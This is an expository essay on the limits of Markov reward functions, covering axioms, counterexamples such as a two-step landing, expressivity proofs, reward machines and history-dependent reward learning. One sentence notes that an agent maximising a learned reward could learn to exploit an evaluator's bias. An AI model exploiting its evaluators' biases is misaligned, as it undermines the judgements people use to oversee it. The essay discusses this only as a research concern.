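Applying the formula repeatedly turns the utility of a flight into a discounted sum. This is the ordinary discounted return if γ(t) is 0.9 for every transition, and a plain sum if it is 1. A transition with a discount of 0 ends the episode, because nothing after it counts. The evaluator's preferences determine both the reward, except for its unit, and the discount factor, which researchers usually choose as a setting of their algorithm. Adding ten points to every step can now change the ordering, because the ordering also covers histories of different lengths and the extra points would favour the longer ones.

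The theorem settles the reward hypothesis only under a particular reading. Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal is a preference ordering over lotteries of finite histories. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onward, the histories it produces are always at least as good. They also let "cumulative sum" include discounts that vary from one transition to the next. The result also holds for an outside evaluator who sees more than the agent does, if the evaluator's preferences over what they see satisfy the axioms.

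### No reward fits the landing example

The landing evaluator ranks smooth–smooth first, rough–rough second and the two mixed approaches last. Let the reward be a for a smooth step and b for a rough one. Then smooth–smooth has a return of 2a, rough–rough 2b, and each mixed approach a + b. Ranking smooth–smooth above the mixed approaches requires 2a > a + b, so a > b. Ranking rough–rough above them requires 2b > a + b, so b > a. These can't both be true, so no choice of a and b produces the evaluator's ranking.

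Discounting the second step or scoring it on a different scale doesn't help. Smooth–smooth and rough–smooth have the same second step, so ranking smooth–smooth higher requires smooth to score higher than rough on the first step. Rough–rough and smooth–rough also have the same second step, but ranking rough–rough higher requires rough to score higher on the first step. This argument uses only the ranking, so it holds for any choice of utilities.

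The utilities show where the axioms fail. Suppose a smooth step on its own has a utility of 1 and a rough step on its own has a utility of 0, so smooth is better by 1. If a rough step comes first, the utilities become −1 for rough–smooth and 0 for rough–rough, so a rough second step is better by 1. To reverse the preference this way, the formula would need a discount of −1 for a rough step, but the theorem doesn't allow discounts below 0.

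A smooth first step causes a different problem. Smooth–smooth (2) is better than smooth–rough (−1) by 3, so the preference for smooth over rough is now three times as strong and the discount would have to be 3. But with a reward of 1 for the smooth first step, a discount of 3 gives smooth–smooth a utility of 4 instead of 2. No other discount works either, because a rough step has a utility of 0 on its own, so smooth–rough gets a utility of 1 instead of −1 whatever the discount is.

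The ranking of the four approaches doesn't determine the utilities of single steps, but no choice of those utilities solves the problem. If the evaluator prefers a single smooth step to a single rough one, a rough first step reverses that preference. If the evaluator prefers the rough one, a smooth first step reverses it. If the evaluator is indifferent, either first step creates a preference. Bowling and colleagues attribute an earlier counterexample to a violation of the same axiom. In that example, the agent should take opposite actions in two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state, whereas the landing evaluator wants matching steps.

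This failure would be easy to miss in practice. A reward of 1 for smooth and 0 for rough makes smooth–smooth the best approach, so an agent that always flies smoothly will do exactly what the evaluator wants. But if a gust makes the first step rough, the agent maximizes this reward by flying the second step smoothly, which produces one of the evaluator's two worst outcomes. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for constructing the reward and discounts from an evaluator's preferences, but it would not detect the failure either. It uses only preferences about single transitions, each transition repeated twice, and lotteries over these, so it would never use the landing evaluator's preferences about mixed approaches. The algorithm is meant for preferences that already satisfy the axioms, so someone has to check separately that they do.

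### Other routes to the formula

Bowling and colleagues built on two earlier derivations. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a reasonable set of preferences has to fit a constant discount factor, and found that it doesn't. His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The utilities are:

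| What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stays on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stays on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stays on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Starts on the middle path and jumps to the low one at once | 80 |
| Does the same after waiting one step | 70 |
| Starts on the high path, jumps to the middle one at once, then to the low one | 70 |
| Does the same after waiting one step | 60 |

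No constant discount γ below 1 can reproduce these utilities, although nothing in the list looks unreasonable. The reward for a step would have to be 70 − 80γ along the middle path and 60 − 70γ along the high path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is always positive, so staying on the middle path forever would have to be better than staying on the high path forever. But staying on the middle path has a utility of 0, and staying on the high path has a utility of 50. A discount that varies by path can reproduce the utilities, with 0.5 for steps along the high path, 0.875 for the middle path and 0.9 for the low path.

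Pitis's discounts can even exceed 1, which makes what follows a step count for more, as long as the weight on the distant future eventually shrinks toward zero. He gives a version of the cliff example in which an agent trying to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle one. Even with a discount of 1.2 for each attempt, the plan has a finite utility of 182.5, because the agent is almost certain to trip eventually.

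The derivations also differ in what the evaluator compares. Pitis applies his axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy, because it is unclear whether to judge a single trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. For example, a flight that nearly crashed could be judged by its safe landing or by how close it came to crashing. But he acknowledges that there is no obvious way to ask people for preferences over these pairs. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply their axioms to trajectories, which a person can watch.

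Their weakest addition to the four axioms is memorylessness, under which a future that is better than another stays better whatever came before. This gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier on everything after it. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes every multiplier at 1, so one can improve each part of a flight without considering the rest. The strongest axiom makes only the starting and final states matter, as in chess or tennis. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast such games with gymnastics and diving, where it matters how the athlete performs. Judges could still score a performance as a sum by adding up marks for each element, but a sum fails when an element's value depends on what came before it, as in the landing example.

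| Derivation | What the evaluator compares | Added to the four axioms | Multiplier on what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Starting states with policies | An assumption that history is irrelevant, and three more axioms | Positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Trajectories | Memorylessness | Positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Trajectories | Additivity | Always 1 |
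| Bowling and colleagues | Histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Between 0 and 1 |

None of these can represent the landing evaluator, because no multiplier in the last column is negative.

Someone who cares only about the best policy doesn't need a reward function that ranks every policy correctly. Pitis proves that for preferences satisfying his axioms, and for any constant discount below 1, there is a reward function under which the right policy is optimal and has the right utility. But as the cliff example shows, this reward can rank the other policies in the wrong order. That is a serious problem in preference learning, because the evaluator mostly compares imperfect behaviour and training may never reach the optimum.

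### Reason or convenience

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) warns that a goal written as a Markov reward must obey all five axioms, and that whoever writes the reward should ask whether this is appropriate. The argument for each axiom is different.

Transitivity is the easiest to defend. Bowling and colleagues say that no coherent goal can involve cycles. Completeness is much harder to defend, as the case of the quicker and the gentler manoeuvre suggests. Abel and colleagues quote Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length.

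Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an intuitive argument for independence, in which someone has already tossed the coin but hasn't shown it to you. Your choice matters only if it landed tails, in which case you get the option you chose, so you should choose the one you prefer. Critics reply that people reasonably care about risk across the whole lottery, and Abel and colleagues count risk-sensitive goals among those that independence excludes.

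Some of these goals look odd. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the evaluator penalizes variance heavily enough, the best policy is to add 1 after receiving 0 and add 0 after receiving 1, so that the total is always 1. The agent gives up a point to make its total more predictable. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a failure of temporal γ-indifference, but the evaluator also violates independence, because it prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1 but prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2.

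The axioms allow a more ordinary kind of caution. Suppose each step has a score of zero or more, G is the total score, and the evaluator's utility is 1 − e^(−G), so extra points matter less as the total rises. This utility fits the formula of Bowling and colleagues if a step with score g gets a reward of 1 − e^(−g) and a discount of e^(−g).

Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average also conflicts with independence. Suppose a pilot wants to fly fast but has to keep average roughness at 1 or below. A fast flight has a roughness of 2 and a slow one has 0. If a coin lands heads, the pilot must fly slowly, and if it lands tails, the pilot can choose. Before the toss, the pilot plans to fly fast on tails, because that gives an average of 1. But once the coin has landed tails, a fast flight would have a roughness of 2 for certain, which is over the limit, so the pilot switches to the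 slow one. Bowling and colleagues call the requirement not to switch in this way sequential consistency. They show that it follows from independence, and they find it much harder to reject than independence. I think they are right, which makes independence reasonable to ask of an evaluator, though not beyond dispute.

Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an evaluator for whom no benefit justifies even the smallest added chance of disaster. A single number can't represent this preference, so the agent uses two. It compares options by safety and looks at the ordinary reward only to break ties. In their example, the agent gives up a high reward when a safer route exists, but takes the reward when both routes are equally dangerous. This ordering is coherent, so reason alone doesn't require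 continuity. But a pilot with this ordering would accept any delay to reduce the chance of a crash by one in a trillion. For most tasks, a very large but finite penalty is probably closer to what the evaluator thinks.

Memorylessness, the assumption that the past can be ignored when comparing possible futures, has the weakest justification. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue for it by analogy. If the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it seems reasonable that it also contains everything needed to compare possible futures. But judging a flight can require information that predicting it does not. The aircraft's position and speed may be enough to predict where it goes next, but the landing evaluator will still want to know whether the last step was rough.

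A person can care about the past and still be consistent over time. Bowling and colleagues give an example of inconsistency in which someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 comes. The landing evaluator never changes their mind like this. Before the approach, they think a rough first step should be followed by a rough second one, and they still think so after a rough first step. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for people like this, whose preferences can depend on the whole history but who always agree with their future selves once the next state is known. Such preferences still have a step-by-step formula, but the way it treats time and risk can depend on the past.

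Pitis separates these two ideas, using one axiom to require that plans agree with later choices and a separate assumption to make the history irrelevant. His justifications for that assumption are mostly practical. One can consider only choices made at the start, accept the assumption as a limit on how the agent works, or redefine the state to include whatever part of the past matters. None of these shows that an evaluator who cares about the past is making a mistake. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that the field arguably chose its rules for combining rewards because they make the total easy to compute. That seems a fair description of temporal γ-indifference. There is no reason to treat an evaluator's violation of it as an error to correct.

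### What a reward number stands for

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They compare rewards to sentences, which can differ in form but have the same meaning, as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" do. A reward function's meaning is the preference ordering it stands for, so two functions that produce the same ordering mean the same thing. For example, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the preferences unchanged.

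Less obvious changes to the rewards can also leave their meaning unchanged. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also rewards herself for running faster than the day before. If she loses no reward for slowing down, she collects the most extra reward by repeatedly improving and slipping back. If she loses as much for slipping back as she gains for improving, the extra reward leaves her best course of action unchanged. A large reward on one transition may therefore be a bonus for progress that later penalties cancel, so it should not be read as a measure of how highly the evaluator values that moment.

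Abel and Ho sometimes treat two goals as having the same meaning when they lead to the same best behaviour, and sometimes when they rank all policies in the same way. The landing example shows how much these two standards can differ. A reward of 1 for smooth and 0 for rough matches the evaluator's ranking for the best approach but not for the other three. If the evaluator also compared flawed landings, a reward that doesn't preserve those rankings leaves out part of what the evaluator said.

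In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, differences in utility come from choices between gambles, such as the one-in-three chance that makes the landing evaluator indifferent. Preference learning with the Bradley–Terry model instead infers differences in reward from how often the evaluator picks each option. The two can differ, because an evaluator may choose one flight over another 95% of the time simply because the difference is easy to see, and still be unwilling to take much risk to get the better one. Training maximises the expected reward, which treats the fitted differences as if they had come from gambles. If researchers never ask about gambles, the reward could rank every individual flight correctly and still lead the agent to take risks that the evaluator would refuse.

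## Checking whether a reward can express the task

The axioms cover an evaluator's preferences over every conceivable history. Someone training an agent usually has a narrower problem, because the environment fixes the states, the actions and the chance that each action leads to each state. If they know the environment, they can check directly whether any reward over its transitions expresses the task. Such a reward can exist even when the evaluator violates the axioms, if the violations only concern histories that the environment never produces.

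If the task is only to follow one deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for the policy's actions and −1 for all others always works. But writing this reward requires knowing the right action in every state. It also penalizes all departures equally, so a slight wobble gets the same −1 as steering into the ground. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, want the reward to also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

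### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward he receives. They ask whether Alice can always find a reward function that conveys her task to Bob. She can state the task in one of three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies, with every other policy unacceptable.
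- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave pairs unranked. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least to reach a subgoal in under 20.

A reward function expresses the task if its returns agree with every comparison Alice makes. For policies, the relevant return is the expected one from the starting state. The returns of pairs she left unranked can be in any order, so gaps in her ordering are not a problem. Ordering trajectories is the closest to preference learning, in which the evaluator compares recorded behaviour.

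A reward function can express a set of acceptable policies in a strict or a looser sense. In the strict sense, all the acceptable policies must tie for the highest return. In the looser sense, their returns can differ, as long as each is higher than the return of every unacceptable policy.

### Opposite actions in two states

Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task there are cases that no reward over transitions can express. Their main example has two states and two actions. Every action moves the agent to the other state, and the acceptable policies are those that take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other.

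Under the strict standard, both acceptable policies must be optimal. If the first is optimal, action 1 is optimal in the first state and action 2 in the second. If the other is optimal too, action 2 is optimal in the first state and action 1 in the second. Both actions are therefore optimal in both states, so always taking action 1 is also optimal, and so is always taking action 2.

The task can't be expressed under the looser standard either. Suppose the agent always takes action 1, and that switching to action 2 in the first state would add x to the return, while switching in the second would add y. The acceptable policies each switch in only one state, so one gains x and the other gains y. Both must beat the policy that always takes action 1, so x and y must be positive. But then always taking action 2 gains x + y, which is more than either acceptable policy gains. Abel and colleagues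 add that no other discount factor or set of transition probabilities would make the task expressible.

Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this task into the landing example.

Whether a reward can express a task can depend on whether the acceptable policies must tie or only have to beat the unacceptable ones. Suppose that always taking action 2 is the only unacceptable policy. If the other three policies must tie, x and y both have to be zero, and the unacceptable policy ties with them, so no reward works. If the three only have to beat it, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 is enough. An evaluator who says that several flights are acceptable should also say whether they are equally good or only better than the unacceptable ones.

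Abel and colleagues also give a more everyday example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent may start in any cell and all four policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so wandering about is optimal too. The state is only the agent's position, so the reward cannot depend on the direction of the last move.

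### Searching for a reward

A computer can check whether any reward function expresses a given task. Abel and colleagues first calculate how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits if rewards are discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Since only the rewards are unknown, requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

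A reward of zero everywhere would make all policies tie, so the program also requires the better policy in each comparison to score higher by some margin, and it maximizes that margin. If the margin cannot exceed zero, no reward expresses the task.

Comparing every pair of policies quickly becomes impractical. Four states and three actions already allow 81 deterministic policies, and each extra state triples the number. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If the acceptable policies beat all their neighbours, they beat every other unacceptable policy too. This is because improving the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one. The optimal policy must be acceptable, because otherwise improving an acceptable policy would lead out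 of the set through a neighbour that beats it. Improving an unacceptable policy must therefore eventually lead into the set, and the last policy before it enters is a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy, so the acceptable policies beat the starting policy as well.

Trajectories are simpler to check because one only has to count the transitions in each recording. The proof that no reward fits the landing example was a calculation of this kind, done by hand. One could run the same program on an evaluator's answers without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. But a single careless answer can make the inequalities contradictory, so a failure on real answers does not prove that no reward fits the evaluator's ordering.

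The search is efficient only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues show that if every reward has to be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function fits an ordering of policies is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

They also used the program to measure how often no reward function can express a task. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

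In nearly every setting, some sets of acceptable policies had no suitable reward. Noticeably more sets had one under the looser standard than under the strict one. Larger sets were harder to express, and the share of sets with a suitable reward fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they used.

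The experiment drew sets of policies at random, and people don't choose what they want at random, so it is a poor guide to how often a reward can't express a real task. Its result on how differences between policies affect whether a reward exists is more useful. If all the flights that a pilot accepts are variations on one way of flying, a reward probably exists. A reward is less likely to exist when the pilot accepts several quite different ways of flying but not mixtures of them.

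In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without entering a fire, with a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a safe direction and relied on a slip to make progress. With a reward from the linear program, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The usual reward didn't convey how much caution the designer wanted, even though it looks like a natural description of the task.

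### One reward for several environments

A reward that expresses a task in one environment may fail to express it in another. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that have the same states and actions. A coin toss decides whether the agent starts in state 1 or state 2, and the task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. An agent that does the task ends up in state 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 expresses the task. In the second environment, the effects of the actions are reversed. An agent following the same policy ends up in state 2, so the two rewards have to be swapped to express the task.

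This proof only covers rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, giving 1 for the right action in each state works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for rewards that depend on actions, and a small example shows that they do. Suppose a pilot considers flying smoothly only during the cruise exactly as good as flying smoothly only during the approach, however long each phase lasts, and considers both better than flying roughly throughout. If both phases last ten steps, the extra reward for a smooth step over a rough one must be the same in each phase. If the cruise lasts 20 steps and the approach lasts ten, the extra reward must be half as large in the cruise as in the approach. Both conditions hold only if the extra reward is zero, but then flying roughly throughout would earn just as much reward.

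A designer who knows all the environments in advance can put their constraints into one linear program, which will find a common reward if one exists. In preference learning, the environments often aren't all known in advance. For example, an evaluator may compare flights in a simulator before anyone knows where the trained agent will fly, and a reward that fits all of those comparisons can still rank policies wrongly on another route.

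### Behaviour or outcomes

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal by the behaviour that the designer wants. In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, an agent that takes action 2 in the first state never reaches the second. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the first state and would take action 1 in the second. No reward can rank it above the policy that would take action 2 in both states, because the agent behaves identically under either policy. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal should concern outcomes, and these two policies have identical outcomes, so neither is preferable. They also worry that if a goal is simply a policy, there is little role for intelligence beyond carrying it out.

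The objection does not remove the case of opposite actions, because there the acceptable and unacceptable policies produce different histories.

In the grid example, whether reward really fails to express the task depends on where the agent can start. With one fixed starting cell and no slipping, a reward can make the agent keep going in whatever direction it chose first. It gives 1 for any move from the starting cell and for any later move directly away from that cell along its row or column, including pushes against the edge of the grid, and 0 for all other moves. The four policies still don't beat all others, because some policies differ from them only in cells the agent never visits. An evaluator who judges outcomes would not care about those cells. But if the agent can start anywhere, reward does fail to express the task.

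I think Bowling and colleagues are right about this for preference learning, at least while the environment stays the same, because an evaluator who watches flights has no evidence of what the agent would do in a state that never comes up. But a state that never comes up in training may come up later, when a gust or an engine failure puts the aircraft in it. Abel and colleagues do not report how many of the failures in their experiment involve states that never come up, which is another reason not to read much into the fractions.

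### Balance, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate studied three kinds of task that people might want and asked when a single reward with a fixed discount factor can reproduce each task's whole ranking of policies.

A task with several aims has a separate reward for each one. Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for smoothness, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 5 on both. An evaluator who judges each policy by its lower score prefers the third. No weighted sum of the two scores ranks the third policy above both others, because its total is always the average of theirs. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward reproduces a ranking based on several aims, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot reproduce a ranking by worst score, by the number of targets met, or by one aim subject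 to a minimum on another. It also cannot reproduce the strict priority for safety that Shakerinava and colleagues represent with two numbers.

Their example of risk is a choice between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious evaluator may still prefer the certain 5. Taking the square root of each return would capture this caution, since the certain option would score 2.24 and the gamble would average 1.66. But the square root of a sum is not a sum of step-by-step rewards. The value of another point depends on how many the agent already has, but a reward for the current transition cannot depend on that total.

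Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant and a change of unit, so the same gambles are best under both. The cautious utility 1 − e^(−G), where G is the total score, is an exception only because its discount changes from step to step. Environments where each state can be reached in only one way are also an exception. Each state then identifies the full history, so the reward can depend on the running total. But the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write such a reward, and the reward would not carry over to another environment.

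The third kind of task, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A pilot might want to stay within gliding distance of a runway in case the engine fails. On a known map, a designer can mark every state from which the aircraft could not glide to a runway and penalise entering it. Those marks would be wrong on a map with different runways. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match any modal task in a given environment, but that no single reward matches it in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. They argue that such instructions are useful when a simulator underestimates danger, because an agent that avoids risky states has some protection against the simulator's errors.

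These results are about exact rankings. A reward that puts a few similar policies in the wrong order may still train a good agent. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse an agent can do if the designer approximates one of these tasks with an ordinary reward, and that question may matter more in practice.

### Several rewards and other languages

One response is to give the agent more than one reward. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) sets a minimum for the return from each reward and accepts any policy that meets all the minimums. This solves the case of opposite actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, suppose action 1 earns 0 on both rewards, while action 2 earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. If the minimums are 2 and −8, the discounted number of times the agent takes action 2 must be between 2 and 8. Always taking action 1 gives 0 and always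 taking action 2 gives 10, so both policies fail. If the agent alternates between the states, the two acceptable policies give about 4.7 and 5.3, so both pass.

Miura proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided no acceptable policy has the same expected visits as an unacceptable one. The method never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, though that number can be very large.

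The method can fail to exclude unacceptable policies that choose at random. In the landing example, suppose the agent gets a point for a smooth first step and a point for a rough second step, and its expected total must be exactly 1. Smooth–smooth and rough–rough both score 1, while the mixed approaches score 2 and 0. But an agent that tosses a coin at each step also scores 1 on average, and half its landings are mixed. Adding more rewards can't exclude this agent, because at each step it flies smoothly as often as an agent that tosses one coin before the approach and then flies both steps the same way. It therefore meets every minimum that the two acceptable policies meet. The method also only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable, so it doesn't capture the evaluator's preference for smooth–smooth over rough–rough.

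Designers can also drop the sum of rewards and state the goal in another formal language. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 such languages. One language counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. In linear temporal logic, one of the 17, the designer writes a formula that is true or false of a whole trajectory, such as "eventually land and never fall below the safe altitude", and the agent maximises the probability that the formula is true. Another language scores a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. A third, the reward machine, adds a small memory to an ordinary reward.

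Each of these three languages can express a task that the other two cannot, and Subramani and colleagues found two more that can each express a task the others cannot. The most expressive languages include arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers, which can describe almost anything but are generally too hard to optimise. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no language is both dominant in what it can express and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

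A modest gain in expressiveness can require less computation. Abel and Ho list ten alternatives to the ordinary reward and class eight as more expressive. Several of these, including average reward and some risk-sensitive objectives, still allow dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Abel and Ho also cite 2025 work on goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

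Most of this research assumes that the designer can state the goal, but an evaluator who understands it only tacitly cannot. Subramani and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods, including the one that taught a simulated robot to do backflips, assume an ordinary reward from the start. A network that takes one transition and returns one number cannot learn a goal that depends on anything beyond that transition, however many comparisons the evaluator makes.

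## Choosing what the reward function can see

The designer decides what a transition contains, and this limits what a reward over transitions can express. The reward can't penalise a steep roll if the state holds only the aircraft's position, but if the state holds the entire flight so far, the reward for the latest step can depend on anything that has happened. Describing an evaluator's latent reward as "over transitions" therefore means little until someone has defined what a state contains.

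### Missing features and missing history

A reward function may lack a feature that the evaluator uses. Suppose a pilot marks flights down for passing close to a thunderstorm, but the recorded state leaves out the weather. The pilot may then rate two flights with identical records differently, but any reward function based on those records has to give them the same return. Collecting more comparisons won't help, because the records don't include the weather.

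Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) describe a case like this in *Rewarding DINO*. They trained a network to score camera images of a robot arm by how well its task was going. They chose to make the score depend only on the present moment, and used two cameras so that one could show what was hidden from the other. The network picked the better of two moments more than 80% of the time when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, which should have been easier to judge. They attribute this to moments that look alike but have very different rewards, since the network can't pick out the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper.

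A reward function may also lack information about earlier steps. In the landing example, the state records whether the current step is smooth or rough, but the evaluator's judgement of that step also depends on the one before it.

Memory can make up for a missing feature if earlier records reveal it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which a treasure is worth something only if the agent has already collected a key, but the state gives only the agent's position. The designer can add "has the key" to the state or let the reward depend on where the agent has been. Either works, because the agent's past positions show whether it reached the key. If the treasure's value depended instead on whether there had been a thunderstorm, remembering past positions would not help.

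The past often gives only partial evidence about what is hidden. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that two histories can end in the same observation but support different beliefs about the hidden state. For example, a runway may be 90% likely to be icy given one history and 10% likely given another. If a fast landing on ice carries a 10-point penalty, the expected penalty is 9 points after the first history and 1 point after the second. A reward function that depends only on the latest observation has to give both landings the same penalty.

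### Repairing the landing example

The landing example needs one extra item in the state, which says whether the previous step was smooth or rough, or that there was none. Let a smooth step earn 1 and a rough step 0, and subtract 2 whenever a step differs from the one before it. The totals are:

- smooth–smooth: 1 + 1 = 2
- rough–rough: 0 + 0 = 0
- smooth–rough: 1 + 0 − 2 = −1
- rough–smooth: 0 + 1 − 2 = −1

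The totals match the evaluator's ranking. They also equal the utilities from the evaluator's break-even gamble, so an agent that maximises this reward will take the risks the evaluator would take. If a gust makes the first step rough, a second rough step earns 0 and a smooth one earns −1, so the agent now flies the second step roughly, as the evaluator wants.

The agent needs the stored step too, because otherwise it can't tell which second step to fly. Bowling and colleagues cite 2022 work by Abel and others where a simple way of constructing states also resolves the case of opposite actions in two states.

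### Reward machines

For longer tasks, researchers often write the memory as a reward machine, an automaton with a few states separate from those of the environment. After each transition in the environment, a labelling function lists the relevant events that just occurred. These events and the machine's current state determine the machine's next state and the reward.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, give the example of a robot that has to visit the left office, then the right office, and then return to where it started:

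| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Robot reaches the left office | 1 | Left office done |
| Left office done | Robot reaches the right office | 2 | Both offices done |
| Both offices done | Robot returns to its starting point | 10 | Finished |

Any other event earns 0 and leaves the machine in the same state. Suppose the robot goes to the right office, the left office, the right office again and then back. It earns 0, 1, 2 and 10. The right office earns 0 on the first visit and 2 on the second, so a reward that depends on position alone couldn't assign both values. But if the state includes both the robot's position and the machine's state, the reward depends only on the present, and standard learning algorithms work. They can also learn faster, because for every move they can calculate what the robot would have earned in each of the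 other machine states.

The repaired landing reward is a machine with three states: no step yet, last step smooth, and last step rough.

Someone has to supply the labels, which is a problem when the evaluator's understanding is tacit. A pilot who can't say what makes a step smooth can't write a rule to detect smooth steps. Krug and Neider replace the labels with formulas about the raw state, such as a range of positions, and give an algorithm that infers the machine. It starts with a one-state machine and builds a new one whenever the rewards contradict the current guess. But the algorithm needs an environment that already gives numerical rewards, and an evaluator who compares flights doesn't provide them.

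Noise makes the inference harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) reports that earlier methods, given noisy rewards, either find no machine that fits or produce a huge one that fits the noise. The paper's method works with noisy rewards if the designer knows a bound on the noise. People's answers are also noisy, so a machine fitted to them could grow in the same way.

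Other researchers have tried to do without numerical rewards. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) describes an algorithm that learns reward machines from preferences and from equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed machine is correct. A pilot may find it easy to give preferences but be unable to check a finished machine. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes a method that infers a machine from an agent's states and policy, without rewards or labels, and requests longer trajectories to improve the data. The method was demonstrated in small grid worlds. In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton produces the preferences instead of a person. This setup can test whether a method recovers a known rule, but not whether a person's judgements follow one.

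### Learning the memory from judgements

Early and colleagues let a neural network learn what to remember. They suppose that the evaluator watches a trajectory from start to finish and carries along some hidden information h:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

At each step, the rule δ updates h using the current state and action, and the reward R depends on the updated h. Early and colleagues suggest that h can represent either a feature of the environment that the evaluator notices but the state omits, or something about the evaluator, such as a mood or bias caused by earlier events. The difference matters in training because if h represents a bias, an agent that maximises the fitted reward will learn to exploit that bias.

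They tested the idea on five tasks, including the one with the key. The network learned from a total score for each trajectory, not from comparisons. On the key task, the average squared error in predicting these totals was 7.8 for a network without memory and about 0.4 for the best networks with memory. The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the learned h as part of their state. With the best design, agents came close to those that had the true reward and the true hidden information, and did better on two tasks. Agents with the true reward but no hidden information did poorly.

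In nearly every test, the researchers' best network with fewer than 30% of its labels swapped still did better than the memoryless network with none swapped. However, a program produced all the scores, using rewards designed to depend on the past. The researchers also limited h to two numbers, knowing that two would be enough. So the study shows that a network can recover a small memory when one exists, but it can't show that people's judgements contain one.

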